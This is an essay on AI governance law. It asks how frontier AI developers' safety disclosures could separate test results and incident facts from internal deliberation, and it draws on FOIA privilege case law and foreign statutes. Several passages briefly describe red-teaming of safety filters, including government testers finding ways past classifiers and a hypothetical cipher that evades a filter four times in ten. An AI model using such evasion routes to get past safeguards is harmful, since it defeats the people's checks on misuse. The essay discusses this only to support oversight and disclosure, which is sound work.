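# Separating safety facts from internal deliberations in what frontier AI developers must disclose

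## The documents a developer produces and the reasons for keeping them secret

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they run safety evaluations, which test for risks of serious harm by measuring what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent. Developers publish many of the results in a model card or system card, a document released with the model that describes it and the tests. Some also write risk reports, in which they argue from evidence how much danger their models pose.

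Lawmakers have begun to require some of this information. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). But a developer's staff also debate the models they test. They draft memos, make recommendations, raise objections and change their minds. Lawyers call the advice, recommendations, drafts and debate that precede a government decision deliberative material, and governments shield much of it from disclosure. A regulator may find it difficult to demand a developer's test results and the facts of its incidents while leaving the internal debate private, because results and debate often appear in the same document.

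### From a test to a published account

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the steps between a test and a release, and the records they leave. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was overhauling its safety controls by August 2026, but the sequence is still a useful guide to what a developer has in its files. Suppose that OpenAI wants to release a model that might help a novice make a known biological weapon.

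The earliest records are raw outputs. Testers question the model about five stages of making such a weapon, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. To see its full ability, they use a variant that almost never refuses, at its highest settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). This is called elicitation. Others can use the transcripts to check the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low score may reflect a real limit of the model or merely a poor test, and that full transcripts can show which.

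Staff then compare the scores from automated tests with "indicative thresholds" that OpenAI set beforehand. A score above the threshold suggests that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. A score below it doesn't rule this out, because better elicitation might have raised the score. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

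The company then analyzes the results in a Capabilities Report, which combines the scores with observations that affect how to read them. It makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, not only the scores, and may first order slower work such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. A Safeguards Report lists the ways in which the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the risk that remains, and the limits of the information. This report can therefore contain measurements, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter catches, and estimates, such as the remaining risk, in adjacent paragraphs.

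Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. It sends its recommendation and rationale to the company's leadership to advise the person who will decide.

The framework does not provide a document for recording dissent. The group's chair makes any final decision the group needs, and an employee who suspects a breach of the framework can raise a concern under a separate policy. If a member only loses an argument, the objection would be recorded in comments on a draft, meeting notes or messages. The decision-maker can use these records to judge how firm the recommendation is. After an accident, they would also be evidence of what the company knew.

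The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. Leadership can act without the advisory group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice, staff also record why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This record establishes who is responsible, and later reviewers can compare it with what happened.

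The last document is the published account. OpenAI undertakes to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each risk category, its reasoning for the release and any other decisive context, though it may redact or summarise to protect, for example, intellectual property or safety. The company has therefore already promised the public its reasons as well as its test results. However, these are the reasons it settled on, and the list does not include the advisory group's recommendation or anyone's objections to it.

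A risk report also mixes evidence and argument, but it can cover several models at once. In one section of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. One of them, METR (2026), reviewed the section using non-public material and did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. As this disagreement shows, the headline finding of a risk report is a judgment, even though the company publishes it as safety information. Such reports can still reveal many facts. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of them at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the 186-page edition of August 2026, he credits Anthropic with revealing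 new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

Incidents produce similar records. Under the OpenAI governance framework, an alert may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user or the press. Staff rate its severity, investigate the root cause, scope and impact, and sometimes write a retrospective on the lessons. They also determine whether the event is a critical safety incident, meaning one serious enough that a frontier AI law requires a report. If it is, they give the authorities the relevant information from the investigation.

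### Candour, commercial value and danger

A developer might want to withhold any of these records, for reasons that have little to do with one another.

One reason for secrecy is candour, the concern that people speak less freely if they expect strangers to quote them. A biologist on the advisory group might write that the laboratory test was too easy and that the company should wait a month. If she expects her memo to appear in a newspaper, she may soften it or raise the point only in conversation, and the chief executive may never hear the warning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator now working inside OpenAI, is bound by a rule that lets staff talk without seeing every remark in print. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or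 Apollo can establish it independently. The rule may serve accuracy as much as frankness, since an engineer's offhand remark can be wrong.

Developers keep some documents secret for their commercial value, because rivals could copy or exploit what they read. A full account of a model's training data would expose how the company selects and filters the data, which Charnock and colleagues give as an example of something competitors could replicate. Another example is the share of computing power that a company devotes to its internal models. Disclosing it could reveal research strategy or alert competitors to a new training run well before release.

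The third concern is that publishing some documents could be dangerous. Transcripts of a biological evaluation may contain details of specific pathogens, and transcripts of a safeguard test may show where the safeguard fails. A list of prompts that got past a filter helps the developer repair it, but would help an attacker just as much until the filter is repaired.

The details of a pathogen, the computing budget and the prompts that beat a filter are all facts. Nobody's advice or opinion is in them, and a rule that protected only deliberation would leave them exposed. The biologist's advice to wait a month is the reverse case: it gives a rival very little and an attacker nothing, and candour is the only reason to withhold it. Sorting facts from judgments therefore helps with candour and does nothing to settle the other two claims. For the imagined biological model, the records might contain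 lines like these:

| Record | A line it might contain | Likeliest ground for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | The model's instructions for growing a named bacterium | Danger |
| Scored result | A score just above the indicative threshold | Usually none; commercial value before launch |
| Analysis | The computing power that the tests consumed | Commercial value |
| Analysis | The filter misses requests written in a certain cipher | Danger |
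| Recommendation | Release, but only to vetted laboratories | Candour |
| Dissent | The laboratory test was too easy; wait a month | Candour |
| Decision | Approved, with the remaining risk accepted | Candour, weakly, since the debate is over |
| Published account | The tests and the company's stated reasons | None |

Real documents are harder to sort than the table's categories, because one sentence can raise two of these concerns. Suppose a memo reads, "The cipher gets past our filter in four attempts out of ten, and I would not release until we fix it." An editor could remove the reference to the cipher because it is dangerous, remove the closing advice to protect candour, and leave the failure rate. Freedom-of-information lawyers call this segregation, which means releasing the unprotected parts of a document and withholding the rest. Segregation does not always remove the danger, because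 an attacker can learn from the failure rate alone that the filter is worth attacking.

Some reasons for secrecy also last longer than others. News of a training run loses its commercial value once the model is on sale, so Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on internal deployments, suggest giving some details to regulators and auditors at once and to the public after a short delay. Instructions for growing a pathogen stay dangerous, while a weakness in a filter is dangerous only until the developer fixes it.

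A developer may also want secrecy to avoid embarrassment, which falls under none of the three grounds. The same paper acknowledges that a developer may draw public or regulatory scrutiny if it reveals that its internal models work with little human oversight. Under the Apollo agreement, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but the agreement explicitly rules out requests made simply because a finding is unfavourable. Such a rule is easier to enforce if the developer has to say which ground it relies on for each deletion, because a general claim of "confidentiality" could cover a trade secret, a dangerous detail or a bad result.

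### The public, the regulator and the outside evaluator

The strength of each reason for secrecy depends on who will read the document. For internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public high-level or redacted summaries, and giving regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive details through secure channels.

The risk that a document could help attackers is a much stronger reason to withhold it from the public than from a government body that can store it safely. Anthropic and OpenAI have given British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found ways past them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. A document's commercial value is also a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator that is bound to confidentiality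 and does not compete with the developer, although this protection is only as good as the laws that keep the regulator's files closed.

Protecting candour may be a reason to keep documents even from a regulator that promises confidentiality. A biologist at the company may fear the regulator more than the newspapers, because the regulator can punish her employer. A developer could therefore have a weak case for hiding its filter's failures from a regulator and a stronger one for withholding the memo in which staff argued over them.

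Outside evaluators have seen some of both. Charnock and colleagues, in their study of external testing, describe a range of access. At the low end, an evaluator gets yes-or-no assurances, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the high end, an evaluator reads full internal reports, transcripts and analyses of how well the safeguards work. Non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms can limit the risk of leaks, but they help less when an evaluator works for several developers and unintentionally carries know-how from one to another.

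METR has had relatively full access. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR had seen for an earlier review: five passages missing from the public version, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a draft of an internal review. The draft is deliberative material by any ordinary definition, so its disclosure to METR is some evidence that a company can share part of its internal debate with a trusted outsider without publishing it. An evaluator with this access can also tell the public whether the missing text matters. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

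But this access depends on an agreement whose terms the parties can dispute. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo, METR and two other research organisations, Goodfire and Transluce, would assess its work from inside the company. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. Apollo could complain in public because OpenAI had agreed to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*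 (2026) records.

A regulator with legal powers can demand documents without the developer's consent. The US government can withhold its own records under the deliberative process privilege, a qualified right that covers records that are both predecisional and deliberative, but companies do not have this privilege. A developer's internal debate is private today mostly because nobody has a right to ask for it. Once a statute requires a developer to hand over a document that contains such debate, the developer can claim a comparable protection only if the law grants one.

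## How government privileges separate facts from deliberations

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that "would not be available by law" to someone suing the agency. Courts take this to mean that an agency can withhold such records wherever it could normally claim a privilege in a lawsuit. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* lists the three privileges that agencies invoke most often under the exemption. Two protect lawyers' work, and the third, and most common, is the deliberative process privilege, which protects internal debate.

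In a lawsuit, this privilege is qualified, so an opponent who badly needs a document can sometimes get it. Need doesn't matter under FOIA, because the Supreme Court asks whether a litigant would routinely obtain the document, and one that requires a special showing of need doesn't meet that test. A reporter investigating deaths therefore has no better claim to an agency's memo than someone who is just curious.

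Exemption 5 protects only the government's own deliberations. A developer's memos do not become part of those deliberations when a regulator receives them. In *COMPTEL v. FCC* (2012), a federal court refused to apply the exemption to documents that a company under investigation had submitted in its own interest. Several appeals courts do treat a consultant's advice as internal if the agency asked for it and the consultant acted much like an employee, though the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the exemption does not cover outsiders who seek a government benefit at the expense of other applicants. An agency that asked METR for advice about a model might therefore be able to withhold that advice under Exemption 5. To withhold the developer's own account of the model, the agency would need another exemption, such as the one for confidential commercial information.

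### Advice that comes before a decision

An agency that claims the deliberative process privilege must show that a record is both predecisional and deliberative. A record is predecisional if its author wrote it before the agency adopted the policy it concerns. It is deliberative if it is part of the process of reaching that policy, usually because it recommends something or gives an opinion on a legal or policy matter.

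Judges tell advice from a decision by looking at who wrote a record and who received it. A memo from a subordinate to a superior is more likely to be predecisional than one from a superior to a subordinate, because final decisions usually pass down to the staff who carry them out. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many FOIA cases, let the Justice Department withhold a legal opinion that its Office of Legal Counsel had written for the FBI, because the office could advise the FBI but could not make its decisions. The biologist in the earlier example, who urged her company to wait a month before releasing a model, would easily meet both requirements if she worked for an agency, because she wrote to someone more senior before the decision and recommended a course of action.

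Advice can be privileged even if it never led to a final decision. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), two wildlife agencies had drafted opinions on the harm that a proposed environmental rule would do to endangered species. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then changed the rule, and the agencies never finalised the drafts. Although the drafts were the agencies' last opinions on the original proposal, the Supreme Court let the agencies withhold them because they gave only a preliminary view. With the same protection, a developer whose draft report found a model dangerous could change the model, write a different final report and withhold the draft, so the public would never learn how dangerous the earlier version had seemed.

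Courts give three purposes for the privilege. It encourages frank discussion between subordinates and superiors. It prevents the disclosure of proposed policies before the agency adopts them. It also avoids confusing the public with reasons that were not the actual grounds for the agency's action. The first purpose is the strongest. The third is weaker because an agency can usually prevent confusion by marking a draft as a draft.

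### Limits on the privilege

The privilege protects the advice an agency receives, but the agency must usually release the reasons for its actions. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), Sears asked the National Labor Relations Board for memos in which the office of the board's general counsel had decided whether to bring complaints of unfair labour practices. The Supreme Court ordered the release of memos that closed a case, because they were final decisions with explanations, but let the board withhold memos that opened one, because the litigation was still to come. The Court reasoned that the public is "vitally concerned with the reasons" for a policy an agency has adopted. Other courts have forbidden agencies to build up "secret law", meaning rules that officials apply but never publish.

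Advice loses its protection if the decision-maker adopts it, but following the advice does not by itself count as adopting it. In August 2026 Judge Trevor McFadden considered a report that the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America, had sent to the White House budget office about cutting its own operations. According to LAW.co's text of *National Public Radio, Inc. v. United States Agency for Global Media* (2026), he looked for concrete evidence that the decision-maker had relied on the report's analysis and incorporated it by reference into a final decision, and found none. Under such a rule, a chief executive could write "approved" on an advisory group's memo and keep it private, but writing "approved for the reasons given here" would make it subject to disclosure. Decision-makers can therefore avoid disclosure by giving no reasons, unless another rule requires them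 to.

Congress narrowed the privilege in 2016. An agency must now release even a deliberative record unless it can reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. It also cannot use the privilege to withhold records created 25 years or more before the request. Twenty-five years is far longer than any AI model has stayed on the market, so a rule for developers would need a shorter limit to have much effect.

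Judges expect an agency to explain specifically how disclosure would cause harm. The media agency argued that releasing its proposals would reveal how it ranked its options and make officials less frank with the budget office. It added that some proposals "could be publicly unpopular". That last reason comes close to a fear of embarrassment, but McFadden accepted the agency's account as a whole.

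FOIA also requires agencies to release the unprotected parts of a record when they can reasonably separate them from the protected parts. The media agency's three-page report was easy to divide because completed actions and proposals were in separate places. The first page and a half described what the agency had done, such as putting 994 of its 1,147 federal employees on leave and shutting off radio transmissions. The agency released nearly all of this and withheld the rest of the report, which came under headings beginning "Proposed" and "Future State". Agency staff had reviewed the report line by line, and McFadden read the full text himself and agreed that nothing more could be released.

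### Facts that agencies can withhold

The rule that agencies must disclose facts goes back to *EPA v. Mink* (1973). Members of Congress had asked for documents that officials had prepared about an underground nuclear test for a committee advising the president. The Supreme Court refused to extend the privilege to factual material merely because it appeared in a memo with law, policy or opinion. In *Quarles v. Department of the Navy* (1990), Judge Williams suggested a reason for the distinction: advisers who expect publication may well soften or distort their advice, but are less likely to omit or "fudge" plain facts.

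But some facts reveal what the people who collected them were thinking. Courts therefore also ask whether releasing facts would expose the agency's decision-making in a way that discourages candid discussion. Williams observed that judges had used this question only to protect more material, not to release opinions whose disclosure would do no harm.

The selection of facts can reveal a judgment. In *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Train* (1974), a maker of the pesticide DDT sought summaries that EPA staff had written of a long public hearing to help the head of the agency reach a decision. The D.C. Circuit let the agency withhold them because they would have shown which testimony the staff judged significant.

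In *Mapother v. DOJ* (1993), the same court protected only part of a report. Justice Department staff had written it to help the attorney general decide whether Kurt Waldheim, a former UN secretary-general, could enter the United States. The court protected most of the factual material because staff had selected it from a vast number of documents for an official who had discretion over the outcome. It did not protect a chronology of Waldheim's military career, which it found to be a comprehensive collection of the essential facts with no point of view. By analogy, a list of every test that a developer ran on a model, with dates and results, would resemble the chronology, while twelve transcripts that staff chose to persuade the chief executive would resemble the rest of the report.

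The selection exception has limits even in the D.C. Circuit. In *Playboy Enterprises v. DOJ* (1982), the court ordered the release of a factual report that staff had prepared only so that the attorney general could pass the facts on to Congress. No decision depended on the report, so the choice of facts revealed nothing about a decision. In 2007, the Tenth Circuit declined to follow *Mapother*'s reasoning and held that facts do not become privileged merely because they summarise a larger body of information.

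The Tenth Circuit's caution seems right when the summary is the only record the public could ever see. The hearing in *Montrose* was public, so the requester could read the testimony and missed only the staff's view of what mattered in it. An AI developer's raw test results are private. If a court protected a summary of those results because it was selective, and nobody could demand the results themselves, the public would see neither the facts nor the developer's judgment about which ones mattered. A disclosure rule could safely protect selective summaries only if it also required developers to disclose the complete results.

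Agencies can also withhold facts that they cannot separate from advice. In *Horowitz v. Peace Corps* (2005), the D.C. Circuit protected a whole document because releasing any part of it would have revealed the decision-maker's thinking. A sentence such as "The cipher gets past our filter in four attempts out of ten" is easy to separate from the rest of a memo. The facts in "The cipher result should settle this, whatever the other four tests suggest" are much harder to separate, because the author mentions them only to weigh them against one another.

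Courts have disagreed about how far this exemption protects scientific work. One appeals court extended it to scientists' reports interpreting technical data, where the expert's opinion was part of making policy. Another treated scientific material in an EPA case as purely factual data. In a 1996 case, a district court distinguished test results from discussion of them, and placed EPA scientists' frank exchanges interpreting their tests near the core of the deliberative process. That distinction is useful for AI evaluations, where engineers often agree on a score but disagree about whether the test was any good.

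### Estimates that depend on judgment

A number can look like a fact even when it depends largely on opinion. In the mid-1980s, the US Navy was looking for a home port on the Gulf of Mexico for a group of warships. A study team compared seven sites and estimated what each would cost, including land, dredging, berths, buildings and utilities. Randy Quarles, a newspaper reporter, asked for the records. The Navy withheld the team's analysis, conclusions and cost estimates, but gave him 7,600 pages of other material, along with the ships' dimensions, their crew sizes and photographs of the ports. Quarles sued for the cost estimates.

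Williams held that the Navy could withhold its cost estimates. He wrote that numbers "have a surface precision" that may mislead people into thinking them fixed, though anyone who has asked two contractors to bid on a home improvement knows they are not. The team had to use judgment to project the Navy's needs, study earlier projects and assess possible suppliers. Williams also explained how publicity could make the estimates worse. The team might find one port much cheaper while the Navy preferred another for strategic or political reasons. If officials knew that taxpayers would see the figures, they might not ask for estimates at all, or might ask for ranges too wide to commit anyone. The Navy would then decide with less information, and the public would gain nothing.

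This argument rests on a prediction about how officials behave. The trial court accepted thin evidence for it, a lieutenant's sworn statement that disclosure would make future researchers reluctant to give candid opinions. The reasoning is plausible for estimates that officials can decline to commission, but weaker for measurements that the law requires, because officials can't respond to publicity by no longer commissioning them.

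The case can also support very broad claims of privilege. The Department of Energy (2019) relied on it to withhold a cost estimate, describing such estimates as "inherently non-factual" and this one as the product of "subjective methodological choices". The second description would fit almost any AI safety score, because someone chose the questions, the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and the definition of a pass. If every number that depends on such choices counted as opinion, a developer could withhold nearly all its results.

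A ruling on the 2000 census avoided that outcome. The Census Bureau knew its count missed people, especially minority and disadvantaged people. It surveyed 314,000 households, sorted people into 448 groups by characteristics such as age, race and home ownership, and calculated a correction for each group. A committee of experts could not explain why the corrected totals disagreed with an independent estimate, so the government used the uncorrected count. Two Oregon legislators asked for the corrected figures. The government argued that the figures were a protected opinion because a complex and elastic statistical model had produced them.

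Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Carter v. Department of Commerce*, Judge Goodwin (2002) rejected the argument. He accepted that numbers can be deliberative when they express subjective judgments made to inform a decision, citing *Quarles* as an example. But the sensitive decision here was which set of figures to trust, and nobody could tell from the figures alone how officials had made it. Nor could anyone work out the correction method from them, and the bureau had already published that method. He gave little weight to the claim that the bureau would stop making corrections if it had to release unreliable ones. Inaccuracy is not a ground for withholding data under FOIA, and an agency can warn readers that its data are unofficial.

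Ten years earlier another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, had treated corrected figures from the 1990 census as protected opinion, so the point remains open to dispute. Goodwin's approach is more useful for safety tests. He asked what a reader could learn about the agency's thinking from the number itself, and did not protect the number merely because producing it took judgment. Under his approach, a model's pass rate on a published test would probably be disclosed, even if the company's own experts distrusted it. An estimate of the harm that might follow the model's release would be more like the Navy's dredging costs.

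### A forecasting program that works like a calculator

Software is harder to classify than a number, because the people who write a program build choices into it that the program applies mechanically. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Lynch (2020) decided for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, whether the EPA could withhold part of a program called OMEGA. The agency uses OMEGA to predict how carmakers would respond to a limit on greenhouse gas emissions, because the law requires it to consider the cost and time they would need to comply. Each carmaker can meet a limit through an almost infinite number of combinations of technology, so the agency has to forecast which ones they would choose.

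A run of OMEGA has five stages:

1. Staff load spreadsheets of input data: the vehicles on the market and their emissions, the available technologies and their costs, expected fuel prices, and the emissions limit that they want to study.
2. Pre-processors organise the data. One groups technologies that carmakers might commonly adopt together, and another allows for technologies already in use, so that the program does not count them twice.
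3. The core model works out the standard for each manufacturer's cars and trucks. It then applies different combinations of technology to the manufacturer's fleet until it finds the cheapest way to meet the limit.
4. The program writes the results to output files.
5. Post-processors arrange the results in a more readable form and add some analysis.

The EPA had published five versions of OMEGA over a decade and used to share the latest one with anyone who asked. In 2018 it proposed freezing the emissions standards, relying on another agency's model despite having expressed serious concerns about that model's results. Two environmental groups requested the current version of OMEGA. The EPA released the input files, pre-processors and post-processors, but withheld the core model as deliberative. A trial court agreed with the agency.

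Lynch and his colleagues reversed that decision after looking at where the agency's opinions entered the program. The input files set the constraints, predictions and goals of each run. Very few numbers were fixed in the core model, which performed the same kind of calculation on whatever data it received. Lynch compared the core model to a "specialized calculator". He drew on a 1992 opinion by Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg in a dispute over a government data bank of land records. She reasoned that releasing routine computations, over which an agency has no significant discretion, is unlikely to make officials less candid.

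The EPA replied that the code would reveal which analytical tools the agency had thought worth building. Its example was a part of the program that predicted how car buyers would respond to changes in price and fuel economy. The agency argued that people could learn how it was thinking about consumers by seeing whether the current version contained that part. Lynch answered that the code could show at most that a tool existed, not why staff had built it or what anyone had said for or against using it. The example was also poor, because the last published version already contained the consumer tool with its switch in the "off" position. Almost any government document reflects some choice, and the privilege protects only choices significant enough that exposing them would probably reduce candour.

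Lynch also explained why two earlier cases had been decided differently. In *Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton v. HHS* (1993), a researcher studying disease repeatedly rewrote her programs as her hypotheses changed, so the successive versions recorded her thinking. In *Goodrich v. EPA* (2009), the EPA was still developing its model, and the court treated it as a draft. Lynch took no position on whether OMEGA was a draft in some sense. In a footnote, he limited the ruling to the evidence about this program and accepted that other algorithms might contain policy judgments or assumptions about which data matter.

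A developer's software for producing safety scores has similar parts. For the imagined biological model, the input files might hold the questions, the reference answers, the number of attempts and the threshold for concern. One program sends the questions to the model and counts the passes. By Lynch's reasoning, that program is a calculator, and releasing it would not reveal what the staff thought of the model. An unused test in the code would show only that someone had written it.

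The resemblance weakens when grading requires judgment. If a second AI model grades the answers using instructions about what counts as dangerous help, those instructions contain the kind of assumptions that Lynch's footnote left open. A developer that rewrote them every week as its views changed would have an argument like the one that succeeded in *Cleary*. Lynch located any subjective views in the inputs, but the ruling does not decide whether an agency must release inputs, because the EPA had already released them. Inputs matter a great deal for a safety score, since a reader who doesn't know the questions or the number of attempts can't interpret it. The ruling also concerns only candour, so questions about growing a pathogen might still be too dangerous to publish.

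### The president's privilege covers facts too

The presidential communications privilege protects a president's communications with close advisers. In *In re Sealed Case* (1997), the D.C. Circuit explained that this privilege, unlike the deliberative process privilege, covers entire documents, including the facts in them, and also covers documents written after the decision. The court balanced this breadth by limiting the privilege essentially to the communications of the president, close White House advisers and the staff who work for them. In litigation, a strong enough need for the evidence can still overcome the privilege.

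An ongoing case over military strikes on boats shows how much the choice of privilege can matter. In September 2025, U.S. forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean that the government said were carrying drugs. Three days after the first strikes, the Office of Legal Counsel issued a memo on the government's legal authority for them. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups requested the memo under FOIA, and the Justice Department refused to release any of it. The U.S. government (2026) told the court in May that the presidential privilege covered the whole memo. It claimed the deliberative process privilege only for legal advice and "certain facts".

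On 30 September 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer held that the deliberative process privilege did not protect the memo, as he recounts in a later *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026). The memo had begun as advice, but the Defense Department had treated it as the effective law and policy governing the strikes, and an agency may not apply secret law while calling it advice. The attorney–client privilege failed for the same reason. He held, however, that the presidential privilege might protect the entire memo.

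*Judge rejects Trump admin excuses for withholding OLC memo on Caribbean boat strikes* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reported that the two sides had moved towards agreement on two other exemptions, which in theory would have allowed a limited release with redactions. But when a privilege covers an entire document, the government can withhold all of it. The remaining dispute was over who had read the memo. Engelmayer said the government could lose the presidential privilege by circulating the memo beyond the president's close advisers for purposes other than informing the president's decisions. He ordered the government to give him, privately if it wished, the name and title of everyone who had seen the memo, with the dates and purposes.

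The government asked Engelmayer to withdraw the order. It argued that circulation inside the executive branch could never forfeit the privilege, and that making it submit the list would violate the separation of powers. On 27 October he called both arguments baseless. The dispute continued into late November, when Kalmbacher (2026) reported in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* that the ACLU was urging Engelmayer to reject the government's case for secrecy.

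The presidential privilege may also come to cover more people. According to the law firm Sidley, the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion in August 2026 that extends the privilege to some communications with private advisers. Law & Crime quoted the opinion's comparison to the "kitchen cabinets" of private citizens whom earlier presidents had consulted. Courts may not accept the opinion, because the office that wrote it is part of the executive branch.

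### Why the narrower privilege is the better model

If lawmakers protected developers' internal debate with a privilege like the president's, judges would not have to sort sentences into facts and opinions. They would need to ask only who communicated with whom and why. But the most important safety facts in a company tend to go to its leaders. OpenAI's advisory group, for example, reads the test reports and then advises the leadership. A privilege for communications with the chief executive could therefore cover the most important test results, and a company could protect any awkward result by sending it to the chief executive. The constitutional argument for the president's privilege, that courts and Congress should not intrude on another branch of government, also does not apply to a private company.

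Under the deliberative process privilege, by contrast, an agency must disclose facts unless it can show that they would reveal its deliberations. It must also disclose the reasons for policies it adopts. Sending a document to someone important does not protect the facts in it. A similar rule for AI developers could require them to disclose the scores, the conditions of each test and their stated reasons for release, while letting them keep the biologist's memo private.

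Copying the privilege exactly would be a mistake, though. Its exceptions for selected, entangled and estimated facts would give a developer ample opportunity to hide a result, and an outsider who has never seen the document can't easily challenge the claim that an exception applies. Under FOIA, the privilege also applies no matter how much the requester needs the document, which would be a bad rule for a regulator. In lawsuits, a strong enough need overrides the privilege, so a law could similarly let an agency investigating a death see internal debate that the public could not.

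### Distinctions written into Australian and British law

American judges developed most of these distinctions from a single sentence that does not mention facts, while the Australian and British parliaments wrote theirs into their statutes.

Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982 gives conditional protection to opinions, advice, recommendations and records of consultation in the government's deliberative processes. Section 47C, which took effect in 2010, excludes "purely factual material" from that protection. It also excludes formal statements of the reasons for certain final decisions, much as *Sears* does. Officials must release even deliberative material unless doing so at that time would be contrary to the public interest. Under the 2010 reforms, they may not count embarrassment to the government, or the risk that someone will misunderstand a document, as reasons against release.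 American courts do recognise the risk of public confusion as a reason to protect deliberative documents.

Limiting the exclusion to "purely" factual material does not solve the problem of entanglement. The Australian information commissioner's guidelines say that the exclusion does not cover facts that are integral to the deliberative content, or so intertwined with it that removing them is impractical. But section 47C directly addresses a question that has divided American courts. It does not protect the reports of scientific or technical experts, including reports of test results and reports that give the experts' opinions on scientific or technical matters. If the biologist worked for an Australian agency and wrote in a technical report that the laboratory test was too easy, the section would not protect her opinion, though it could still protect a separate memo advising the agency to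 wait a month.

Section 35 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets a government department withhold information about the making of government policy, subject to a public interest test. Once the policy decision is made, statistical information that officials used as background loses this protection. For other factual background, officials must consider the particular public interest in disclosure when they apply the test. A rule for AI developers could adopt the same timing. A developer would keep its test scores private while it decided whether to release a model, then publish them once it had decided, even if it cancelled the model after a bad result. A rule that applied only at launch would not require publication in that case.

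## Whether private companies need a similar protection for candour

A frontier developer could claim the protection that agencies have for candid internal advice with an argument in four steps:

1. Candid debate among staff leads to better decisions about safety.
2. Staff are less candid if they expect outsiders to read their advice.
3. Publishing only the facts, such as test scores, does not have this effect.
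4. A developer deciding whether to release a model is enough like an agency making policy to deserve the same protection.

American hospitals, universities and companies have made versions of this argument in court since 1970, and judges have become less receptive to it.

### A hospital's review of a death

After Frank Bredice died in 1966, the plaintiff in a malpractice suit asked Doctors Hospital for the minutes of any staff meetings about his death. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), refused to order their release. Judge Corcoran wrote that "constructive professional criticism cannot occur in an atmosphere of apprehension." He thought the meetings would end if a doctor's suggestion could later be used as evidence against a colleague.

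Other judges turned his ruling into a privilege of self-critical analysis, which companies could also claim. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, in *Block Island Fishing, Inc* (2018), describes the test that trial courts now seem to use most. The document must come from a critical self-analysis, the public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information, and disclosure must be likely to reduce that flow. The company must also have expected to keep the document confidential, and have kept it so.

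Corcoran's belief that frank criticism improves safety is the easiest part of the argument to accept, since a hospital that never discusses its errors will probably repeat them. But frank advice helps only if the people giving and receiving it want the same thing. The doctors met after the treatment was over, officially only to improve care, whereas a developer's staff give their advice while the company is waiting to sell the model.

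### Whether disclosure makes people less candid

Corcoran was sure that disclosure would silence the doctors. Twenty years later, in *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court was much less sure that it would have that effect on professors. The university had denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, who complained of discrimination. The commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, demanded her file and those of five men who she said had been treated better. The university withheld colleagues' confidential letters and records of committee debates. It argued that disclosure would stop reviewers from writing frankly, and that weaker candidates would then get tenure.

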